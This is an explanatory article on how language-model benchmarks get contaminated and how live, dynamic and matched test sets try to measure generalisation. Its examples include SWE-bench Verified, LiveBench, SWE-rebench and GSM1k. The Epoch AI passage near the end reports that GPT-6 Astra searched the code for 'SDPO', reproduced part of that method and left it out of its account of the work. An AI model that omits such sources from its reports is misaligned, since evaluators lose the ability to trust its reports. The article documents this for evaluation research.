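# Out-of-distribution and dynamic test sets for measuring how language models generalise

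## What a test of generalisation has to rule out

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. They then train it further on worked examples and graded answers so that it follows instructions. Researchers test what the finished model can do with a benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks, called items here, that each have their own scoring rule. They report the share of items the model gets right.

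A model's test score usually matters only as an estimate of how it will do on other problems of the same sort. Generalisation is the ability to apply what was learned in training to cases that training did not contain. A student who saw the exam paper beforehand may get full marks while knowing very little, and a model that saw the test items in training can likewise score well by recalling them.

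*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple safeguard that researchers used for decades. They split one collection of data at random, trained on one part and tested on the other. That works when the same people control both parts. Today one company assembles the training data, somebody else writes the test, and the test is often on the same public web where the company collects its text.

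### The case of SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability that most leading AI developers were using. Each item starts from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that makes hidden tests pass without breaking anything else. OpenAI had assembled the Verified version itself in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 items, and 500 were kept.

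OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives leaked solutions and faulty tests as the two reasons for dropping the benchmark. The first sign of a leak was that the company's own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 items that the company had judged almost impossible to solve. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that this parameter was probably introduced around version 4.1 of the Django web framework.

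OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns per item to see what details they remembered. All three reproduced the original human fix, or word-for-word details of the problem, for some items. Gemini did so, down to the line numbers, when given little more than an item's identifier. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked, so another model checked whether GPT-5 had given hints in the strongest cases. The transcripts prove that some of the 500 items leaked, but not what share.

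*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled the relevant file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, against up to 53% on outside material. The 53% figure suggests that a model can often guess file paths without having seen the item.

The evidence on faulty tests comes from an audit of 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a specific implementation detail, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned. One set of tests, for example, imports a function named `get_annotation`. The bug report does not mention that name, so a correct repair that uses a different one fails at once. In total, about 82 items were faulty, or 16% of the whole benchmark.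 The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for genuine improvement. The benchmark was therefore close to saturation, the point at which it no longer separates the best models.

The two faults also make each other worse. A test that demands an unstated name fails a model that has reasoned well and passes one that has seen the answer. OpenAI found signs of this and concluded that further gains mostly reflected exposure to the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raised a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated test can inflate the scores of a company's rivals. But the evidence also points to contamination in OpenAI's own model, and the transcripts are published alongside the original fixes, so readers can compare them.

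Although others abandoned SWE-bench, Anthropic continued to use it. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), the company's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening items for signs of memorisation and leaving the flagged ones out of the headline figures. OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Using newer items had made leaks rarer but had not improved the quality of the tests.

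### Contamination and its detection

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Outsiders can seldom check for it directly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what AI companies disclose, found the average falling from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque areas. (The 2025 edition added new indicators and new companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.)

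In exact contamination, the test item appears word for word in the training data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, give the example of "Write a Python function to check if a number is prime". In reworded contamination, the training data contains the same problem in a different form. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, has an item that asks for a function to flatten a nested list, that is, to turn a list containing other lists into one plain list. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found code in a training set that does the same job with different variable names, a different method and a differently worded description. The two texts share almost no long strings of characters, but a model that has learned one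 can solve the other.

Spiesberger and colleagues could search for reworded test items because they worked with Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They searched all of the later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the much larger web-scale part. Every MBPP item had at least one reworded copy, as did about 76% of the items in a set of competition problems from the site CodeForces. They counted any training example that teaches the solution, including a more general problem, so some of these "duplicates" could fairly be called ordinary teaching material. Flattening a list, for example, is a textbook exercise. Verbatim copies are clearer contamination, and at least 49.5% of the test items of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared verbatim in one of Olmo's training sets, an error its developers have since fixed.

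An overlap search compares the test with the training data and flags shared strings, such as any run of 13 words. It requires access to the training data, and it catches verbatim copies far better than rewordings. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the reworded pairs they had found, no single method removed more than 6.5%. A marker string, or canary, is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put into their files so that developers can filter those files out. It helps only if developers filter on it and people who copy the items also copy the string. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both reproduce the string of BIG-bench, an early large benchmark, and that Google prefers other filters. Reproducing the string does not prove that the test items were in the training data, because blog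 posts about evaluation quote it too.

To probe for memorisation, a tester prompts the model to complete a test item, or measures whether the model assigns the item a suspiciously high probability. Long verbatim recall is strong evidence that the model saw the item in training, but a failure to recall it proves very little. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) cites proofs that it is inherently hard to tell whether a model saw a particular text, especially when the training data is vast and the model usually passes over it only once. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes how testers therefore add up weak signals over a whole dataset and compare them with signals from a set that the model cannot have seen. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tried ten detection methods on deliberately contaminated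 models and concluded that later reinforcement learning, which is training on graded answers, conceals the contamination.

Exposure to test data does not always raise a model's score. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes cases in which overlap left scores unchanged, and others in which larger models, or models exposed late in training, gained more. Detecting contamination is therefore not enough to determine how many points to subtract from a score.

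A static benchmark keeps the same items after publication, so the chance that they have leaked into training data grows with every new model. The makers of a dynamic benchmark replace, regenerate or add to the items over time, for example by using only material from after a model's training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. They then have to keep each new batch as correct and as hard as the last.

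### Kinds of distribution shift

An item can be new and still be thoroughly familiar in kind. To describe how far a test lies from the training data, write x for an input and y for the correct output. The data then has a distribution p(x, y), which factors into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) is which output is right for a given input, which defines the task. A test is out-of-distribution (OOD) if either differs between the training and test data, which is called a distribution shift, and in-distribution otherwise.

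Hupkes and colleagues distinguish three main kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the task stays the same, as when a program trained to tell praise from complaint in reviews of older products is given reviews of a new one. In label shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for a mascara. (Others call this concept shift, and use "label shift" for a change in how common each answer is.) In full shift, both the inputs and the task change, as when a translation system has to handle a new pair of languages.

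The types of distribution shift are harder to separate with language models, because the instruction is part of the input. If the same text needs different labels in reviews of different products, a prompt that says "this is a review of a mascara" removes the contradiction, and the change in the answers becomes a change in the inputs.

All three definitions also assume that the training distribution is known. Hupkes and colleagues use a separate category, assumed shift, for studies that claim a difference between training and test data without checking it, often because the researchers have no access to the training data. Many tests of commercial models belong in this category. Calling such a test out-of-distribution is a hypothesis, because nobody outside the company has seen the training data.

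### Five degrees of novelty

It helps to rank new items by how much they differ from the original. An original item might be "Ann has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many are left?", where the answer is 31.

1. Same item reworded: "After giving away 5 pencils from her 3 boxes of 12, how many does Ann still have?" (31)
2. Same template with new values: "Omar has 7 boxes of 15 lemons and gives away 8 lemons. How many are left?" (97)
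3. New item of a known type: "A train carries 84 people. A quarter get off and 10 get on. How many are aboard?" (73)
4. Known task in a new domain: "A patient takes 5 mg twice a day for 14 days. How many 2.5 mg tablets is that?" (56)
5. New task: "Let a ⊕ b mean: multiply the two numbers, then subtract the smaller one. What is 3 ⊕ 12?" (33)

A drop in score means different things for different tests on this list. If a model solves the original problem but fails the reworded one, a plausible explanation is that it memorised the original wording, because the problem itself has not changed. A failure on the invented operation may only mean that the operation is harder for the model.

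Contamination can raise a model's score even on test items it has never seen. Spiesberger and colleagues tested for this with MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of 125 items and then tested it on the other 125. Accuracy on those other items rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as much as on the items whose copies the model had seen. Accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles did not rise. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark, including parts it never saw, but not at related benchmarks. However, Olmo 3 scored near chance on the detective puzzles throughout, so its lack of improvement on them is weak evidence.

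A second experiment used a realistic amount of contamination, with four copies of each of the 125 items among 10,000 training examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the untouched items than the same models did after clean training, though for Olmo part of that difference came from the clean version getting worse. But training on reworded copies of MBPP items also raised scores on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%, which looks much more like learning to program. So contamination can raise scores on items that have no copy in the training data, and such gains are hard to tell from real skill.

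### What a score gap contains

Most of the methods for building new items end in the same measurement, the score gap: a model's accuracy on a familiar test minus its accuracy on the new one. It is tempting to read the whole gap as memorisation. It has four parts:

score gap = advantage from contamination + difference in difficulty + difference in format + sampling error

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used a similar breakdown for image recognition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets for two well-known image collections and split the change in error into three terms: the effect of researchers tuning their models to the old test, the effect of a systematic difference between the old and new images, and chance. The version above divides the systematic difference into difficulty and format. Recht and colleagues also pointed out that results from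 a single model cannot separate the effect of tuning from the effect of different images. Such results cannot separate contamination from difficulty either, so other evidence is needed to estimate those terms.

Suppose a model scores 85% on an old test of 1,000 items and 76% on a new one of 400, a gap of 9 points. People who could not have seen either test score 3 points lower on the new one, so we can attribute 3 points to difficulty if we assume that what is harder for people is equally harder for the model. The old test was multiple choice and the new one is not. The model loses 2 points when it answers the old items without the options, so we can attribute another 2 to format. That leaves 4 points for contamination and chance together.

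The standard error of the gap is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1000 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 400), or about 2.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly ±4.7 points, so the 4 points could be due to chance. With 4,000 new items instead of 400, the margin would shrink to about ±2.6, and the same 4 points would count as evidence of contamination. The true margins are wider, because the estimates for difficulty and format also have errors.

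In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the first term by keeping the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and disguising the code around them. They renamed files, classes and functions, reordered definitions, rewrote the passages near the bug and reworded the report, using a translation layer so that the original tests still applied. Four models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points, with GPT-5.4-mini dropping from 46.8% to 35.6%. Rewording the report alone did not lower the scores of two of the models and lowered a third's by 2 points. Renaming alone lowered the scores of those three by between 6.0 and 7.4 points.

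The disguise might make the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks that postdate the release of GPT-5.4-mini, and the model scored 17.27% (19 tasks) both with and without it. If the disguise had reduced successes by the same proportion as on the old tasks, about a quarter, the model would have solved four or five fewer. This result is evidence against a difference in difficulty, though it comes from one model and a small sample.

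A test also has to rule out the loss of ordinary knowledge as the reason for a lower score. Renaming everything in Django hides a memorised fix, but it also stops a model from using its ordinary knowledge of Django, which a human engineer could legitimately use. Both effects may have contributed to the 11.2 points that GPT-5.4-mini lost. New bug reports from the same famous projects, disguised in the same way, would help to separate them.

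## Collecting questions published after a model was trained

A model cannot have memorised a question that nobody had written when its training ended. Some benchmark makers therefore build tests, called live benchmarks, from sources that keep producing new material, such as programming contests, bug reports and news. The questions are new but usually of a familiar type, so these tests mainly guard against a model recalling particular questions.

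### Scoring by date

The tester needs a source that publishes dated items with answers that a program can check. Programming contests suit this well, because the organisers write new problems for a fixed day and supply the test cases. The tester then records when each item appeared, looks up each model's training cutoff, and scores the model only on items published after it. The earlier items are still useful for comparison, because if accuracy drops suddenly at a model's cutoff, the model had probably seen some of them in training.

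*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies that found such a drop on problems from Codeforces. One of them also found that, among problems published before the cutoff, models did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen copies of the problems in training.

Suppose a contest site publishes 50 problems a month. Model A's training cutoff is the end of March 2026 and Model B's is the end of December 2025, so Model B has seen none of the problems published from January 2026 onwards.

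| Month (2026) | Solved by model A | Solved by model B |
|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 30 |
| February | 41 | 31 |
| March | 39 | 29 |
| April | 32 | 28 |
| May | 31 | 27 |
| June | 30 | 26 |

Model A solves 120 of the 150 problems from January to March (80%) and 93 of the 150 from April to June (62%), a drop of 18 points. Model B also drops, from 60% to 54%, even though all the problems were published after it was trained, so the later problems seem to be harder. If they are harder by the same amount for both models, difficulty accounts for 6 of Model A's 18 points and contamination for the other 12.

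But 300 problems are too few to be sure of that. A almost certainly did get worse, since the 95% margin on its drop is about ±10 points. The margin on the 12-point difference between the two drops is about ±15, though, so that difference could be due to chance. Three times as many problems would cut the margin to about ±9. Comparing the models problem by problem would usually narrow it further, because both attempted the same problems.

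Real data is also likely to show a more gradual drop than this table, because people keep posting solutions for months after a contest. A model with a March cutoff may have seen many copies of a January problem and hardly any of a March one.

### LiveBench and LiveCodeBench

LiveBench started in 2024 with 18 tasks in six categories, including mathematics, coding and data analysis. A program marks every answer, so no human or model has to judge it. Some tasks draw on new material. In one, a program inserts typing errors into the summary of a recent scientific paper, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. In another, the model has to put the shuffled sentences of a newly released film's plot summary back in order. Other tasks, such as program-generated logic puzzles, are harder versions of older tests and do not depend on recent sources.

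The makers planned to replace a sixth of the questions each month on average, which would renew the whole set in about six months. They replace the oldest tasks and the ones models currently score highest on, and keep the newest questions private for a month. In the second update, they replaced 132 of 1,000 questions.

The rule applies to the benchmark as a whole, regardless of each model's cutoff. The first maths questions came from contests of the previous 11 months, including the early 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. LiveBench changed the wording and the order of the answers, but a model trained on text up to the spring of 2024 could have seen the originals. In one coding task, the model has to complete a partial solution, and the solutions came from a public GitHub page. White and colleagues fairly describe the benchmark as "contamination-limited".

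Replacing the easiest tasks also lowers scores over time. A model that scores 60% one month and 55% a few months later may not have changed, so comparing the scores requires a way to put different versions of the test on one scale.

In the original results, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 64.7%. By May 2026 the benchmark had grown to 21 datasets in seven categories, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a later version, LiveBench 2.0, with seven suites. Five of them test agents, which are models that take actions such as running code or using a browser. Gemini 4 Neon led with 87.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 tied at 84.9%. The makers originally aimed for success rates of 30% to 70% on each task, so by that standard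 the new version is already easy for the best models. The dates are also a problem, because the data is dated 6 November but Gemini 4 Neon came out on 18 November.

LiveCodeBench collects problems from three contest sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Models have to write programs, repair faulty ones, work out what a given program will do, and predict the correct output for a test case. LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench v6* explains that each problem carries its release date, so a tester can select those released after a model's cutoff. This fits the test to each model, which LiveBench's monthly replacement of questions does not do.

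This method works only as long as new problems are added. Version 6 of LiveCodeBench covers contests from May 2023 to April 2025, and LLM Stats still uses it to rank 45 models. For a model trained on text from 2026, all of these problems predate the training cutoff, so LiveCodeBench is a static benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models, now lists LiveCodeBench under legacy evaluations on its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

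### Software repairs and competition mathematics

Nebius, a cloud-computing company, applies the same idea to fixing bugs in whole software projects. Its SWE-rebench (Badertdinov et al., 2025) uses the format of SWE-bench but keeps collecting new items through an automated pipeline. The pipeline searches GitHub for code changes that fix a reported bug and come with tests. A language model works out how to install the project, and the pipeline keeps the item only if the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Nebius runs every model five times per item with the same tools and instructions, and marks results on any bug report older than the model's release.

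Automation makes a steady supply of new items possible, but it does not guarantee good tests. A test can fail before the fix and pass after it, yet still require a function name that the task description never mentions. OpenAI found such tests in SWE-bench Verified through manual review, but adding new items to a benchmark every month leaves little time for that kind of review.

MathArena, a project led by researchers at ETH Zurich, runs models on new competition mathematics problems soon after the organisers release them. Each model attempts each problem four times. A program checks the final answers, and human judges mark the contests that ask for proofs. When Balunović and colleagues presented the project in 2025, they used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty between contests, and found strong signs that models had trained on the 2024 AIME.

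The two AIME papers each year contain 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points of a model's score. Attempting each problem four times reduces the random variation between runs, but not the variation that comes from which 30 problems the organisers chose.

A single contest also becomes outdated quickly, and Artificial Analysis now lists the 2025 AIME as a legacy evaluation too. One response is to use harder sources, as LiveMathematicianBench does by turning theorems from recent research papers into multiple-choice questions every month. Its website, last updated in March 2026, shows each model's accuracy by month, as required for the before-and-after comparison. However, understanding a published theorem is a different skill from solving a contest problem, so LiveMathematicianBench is not a direct replacement for the AIME.

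### Old problems with new dates

A newly published question may restate an older problem. The first problem of the 2025 AIME asks for the sum of all number bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, "17" means b + 7 and "97" means 9b + 7. Soon after the contest, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos pointed out that a question-and-answer site already had the same problem in algebraic form, asking for which b the number b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 has to divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, which sum to 70. A model trained on the algebraic version would only need to rewrite the contest problem in that form.

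Testers should therefore search the web for earlier versions of a problem before calling it new. The old page's existence does not prove that any model used it, and the trick is a standard one that a well-prepared contestant would know.

For factual questions, AntiLeak-Bench by Wu and colleagues checks that the fact itself is new. A program searches Wikidata, a public database of facts, for entries that changed after a model's cutoff, such as a footballer's club. It then writes a question about the new entry and gives the model a Wikipedia text containing the answer. A model that relies on its memory will name the old club. Because the answer is in the text, the benchmark mostly measures reading. The survey by Chen and colleagues classes it under comprehension, together with LatestEval, which builds its questions from recently published texts.

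New items also don't address the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues found. Training a model on ten years of contest problems may raise its score on next month's contest without any leak. This would count as practice for a human contestant, and it is debatable whether it should count against a model. A live benchmark cannot measure how much of a score comes from such training.

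### Uncertain cutoffs and uneven months

Scoring by date requires a reliable cutoff, and many developers publish little about theirs. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) divides training into three stages: general web text, better and more specialised material, and the training that turns the model into an assistant. A stated cutoff may refer only to the first stage. A developer could then use last month's contest problems in the final stage, where models get much of their training in problem-solving, without changing the official date.

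Shankar tries to infer the real timelines by asking models about dates and their own identity. He stresses that all his results are estimates, since there is little public information to check them against. A safer rule is to count only items that appeared after the model's release, as SWE-rebench does when it marks results. But a new model then has no score on its first day, when most people want one. The release date also becomes unreliable if the developer later updates the model under the same name.

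Difficulty varies too, because contest organisers do not aim for exactly the same level every time. The remedy, as in the table above, is to keep testing older models on the new items and see whether their scores fall too. LiveBench can do this because it keeps 40 to 50 models on its leaderboard and budgets for running them all on about 200 questions a month. This check works less well if a new batch is harder only for some models, for example because the problems are longer and older models handle long text less well.

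Small batches make all of this harder to detect. LiveBench has 40 to 100 questions per task. If a model answers half of 50 questions correctly, its score has a 95% margin of error of about ±14 percentage points. Monthly scores on a single task will therefore vary a lot even if neither the model nor the difficulty changes.

### Answers that agents find by searching

An agent with web access can look up answers during the test, which makes its training cutoff much less relevant. In 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI called this problem search-time contamination. They studied agents on three benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the dataset, with the answers, on Hugging Face, where researchers share data and models. When Han and colleagues blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

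For a benchmark as a whole, that is only about half a point. The effect could be much larger for live benchmarks, though nobody seems to have measured it. Contestants often post their solutions within hours of a contest, and the fix for a bug usually ends up in the project's public code. An agent that can search the web may therefore find the answer to a problem that is new to the model, so it matters whether the answer was online when the test took place.

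The simplest protection is to cut off internet access, but this is impossible when testing web research, and LiveBench 2.0 includes suites for both research and browser use. Testers can instead block particular sites, which helps only with copies they know about. They can also restrict the search to pages from before a certain date, but people sometimes edit pages without changing the date. In all these cases, the tester should keep the agent's search logs and check whether it found the answer ready-made.

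### Forecasting questions

ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, has models estimate the probability of future events, so they cannot look up or memorise the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, issues new questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program generates others from regularly updated data, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date.

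The score is based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the first results, expert forecasters clearly beat the best model. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for the experts and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Those figures are over a year old and do not cover the models of late 2026.

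Forecasting removes contamination more completely than any other method in this section, but the answers may take months to arrive. Luck plays a large part in any single result, so the test needs many questions. Questions about related events, such as the prices of ten shares on the same day, provide less information than the same number of independent questions. An agent can also look up the current odds on a prediction market and repeat them, which is a sensible way to forecast but shows very little about the model's own judgement. Forecasting questions measure how well a model judges uncertain events, so the results are weak evidence about its ability in programming or mathematics.

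### Compression of new text

A live test can use newly published text instead of questions. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how well a model predicts such text. This method suits base models, which have had only general training on text and often follow instructions badly.

The method rests on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next, a compression program can use the model's probabilities to store that text in very few bits. A piece of text with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Different models split text into different pieces, or tokens, so Tan and colleagues divide the total by the size of the original text in bytes. For a text of n bytes with tokens x₁ to x_T:

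bits per byte = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ p(x_t | all earlier tokens)

Suppose the text "the cat sat." is three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Encoding the tokens takes 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 in total. The text has 12 bytes, so that is 0.5 bits per byte. Tan and colleagues report the compression rate, which is the compressed size as a percentage of the original. A byte has 8 bits, so the compression rate here is 0.5/8, or 6.25%. In general, bits per byte equals 0.08 times the compression rate in percent.

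They tested 80 models on 7,000 texts collected for July 2026, with 500 in each of 14 categories, among them news, fiction, scientific papers and code. Gemma-4-31B did best, with an average compression rate of 6.00%, or 0.48 bits per byte. Falcon-H1-0.5B, one of the smallest models, had 9.88%, or 0.79 bits per byte. Size explained most of the differences. With P for the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) in billions, the best fit was:

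compression rate = 3.200 · P^(−0.290) + 5.328

According to this formula, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters lowers the rate from about 7.1% to 6.5%. The fit accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models.

The separate categories are more informative about generalisation than the average. Llama-2-7B, from 2023, had a rate of 8.23% on news articles, better than the 8.60% of the much newer and somewhat larger Qwen3.5-9B. The newer model did much better on mathematics papers (6.06% against 7.47%) and Python code (4.51% against 5.96%). Its training may have concentrated on technical material, with gains that did not carry over to news. This explanation is more plausible than memorisation, since neither model is likely to have seen texts from July 2026.

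Tan and colleagues also compared compression of technical text with accuracy on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Models that compressed better also tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.884 (a lower compression rate is better, so −1 would mean that the two orderings match perfectly). This supports the idea that compression measures something useful. But the models range from about half a billion to 36 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better on both, so size alone could produce much of the correlation. MMLU is also a static benchmark, and some of these models may have been trained on its questions.

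Newly published text can contain old material. A news article may quote an earlier one, and a new code file may be mostly copied from another project. Tan and colleagues remove near-duplicates within their collection, but they cannot compare it with training data they do not have. Their method also leaves out the finished assistants that most people use, because compression does not measure how well a model follows instructions. Like any public test, the collection ages and needs regular replacement.

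### How a test expires

A test by the research group Epoch AI shows how quickly this can happen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a task where agents had to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Their methods were measured against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a January 2026 paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had been trained on the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Neither had internet access, which ruled out search-time contamination.

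Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of it, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods it had learned in training. Fable 5 did not improve on the starting point.

Before Epoch had finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO. It did not mention the method in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". Owen and Bye conclude that most of its score came from memorisation. Without the record of that search, the result could easily have been mistaken for a sudden gain in research ability.

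Knowing the method was still not enough for full marks. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several bad results and gave up, and no model matched the original paper. For these newer models, the task therefore tested whether they could carry out a known idea, which is useful to measure, but not whether they could have come up with it themselves. To test that, Epoch would need another paper published after their cutoffs, and the same problem would return with the next generation of models.

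## Writing a matching second test and keeping it secret

A live benchmark needs a source that keeps producing new problems, and many tests, such as those on common misconceptions, have none. A tester can instead write a matched copy, a second test with new items that follow the same specification as the first. If the copy is as hard as the original and no model has seen it, a model that scores higher on the original has probably benefited from some kind of exposure to the original.

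To make a matching test, the tester works out where the original's makers got their material, what they told their writers and which items they rejected. New writers then follow the same rules. Before using the new test, the tester checks that people find the two tests equally hard and cannot tell them apart, and that models trained before the original was published score about the same on both.

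### The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 copies

The best-known early copies come from image recognition. In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used for about a decade to compare programs that name the object in a picture. They took new pictures from the original sources and, for ImageNet, used only photos uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. They hired online workers to check the ImageNet labels, as ImageNet's makers had. Paid students had labelled CIFAR-10, so two of the researchers, both graduate students, labelled the new pictures using the original instructions.

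Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed, though, and the better ones lost less. On CIFAR-10, the new score followed the old one closely:

new accuracy = 1.69 · old accuracy − 72.7

A model with 90% on the old test would therefore get about 79% on the new one, and a model with 95% would get about 88%, so the better model would lose less. If years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the later and better models should have lost more, because their makers had more chances to tune them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest pictures they had collected, models scored almost exactly what they had on the original ImageNet test.

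So a careful copy, made from the same source under the same instructions, was still about 11 points harder than the original. Anyone who copies a test for language models has to show that the new version is not harder too.

### GSM1k

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one, James sends a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week, and the task is to work out how many pages he writes in a year. By June 2024, the best models scored over 95%. To find out how much of this came from memorised problems, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned a matching test, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Its problems are entirely new, unlike those in GSM-Symbolic, which are GSM8K problems with the names and numbers changed.

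The writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took about the same number of steps. They worked without language models and could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the answer had to be a positive whole number. A reviewer checked each problem, another person solved it without seeing the answer, and a separate team audited what was left. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 remained after the independent solving and 1,375 after the audit. Zhang and colleagues then dropped another 170, leaving 1,205, to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

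Three checks compared GSM1k with GSM8K, the test it was written to match. People who tried to find the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing, a difference small enough to be chance. In a 15-minute test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. But the margin of error on that difference is about ±0.8 problems, so people might instead solve about a tenth fewer problems on GSM1k. Two old models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, also did about equally well on both sets, but such early models solve so few arithmetic problems of any kind that this comparison could hardly have revealed a difference.

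The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points. For a model scoring around 80% on both tests, the margin of error on the gap is about ±3 points, so a small gap in one model could be due to chance. A consistent gap across a family of models is stronger evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found one in the Phi and Mistral families, where almost every version did better on GSM8K. Even these models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

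Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs that the models had memorised GSM8K by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the benchmark's test problems. Their measure was the average natural logarithm of the probability per character, which is like bits per byte with the sign reversed. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, but the detailed analysis gives it as the correlation itself, which would make the square only 0.13.) Each extra point of gap went with an increase of 0.012 in the measure, which makes the text of a 200-character problem about 11 times as probable.

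Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL was an exception, with one of the largest gaps even though it did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and that model may have passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models, also exceptions, assigned the text a high probability but had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. A gap can also arise without any leaked items, for instance if developers train on very similar problems or release whichever version of a model scores best on GSM8K.

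### Small gaps in the best models

The leading models of 2024, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, had little or no gap. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have learned arithmetic well enough not to need the memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

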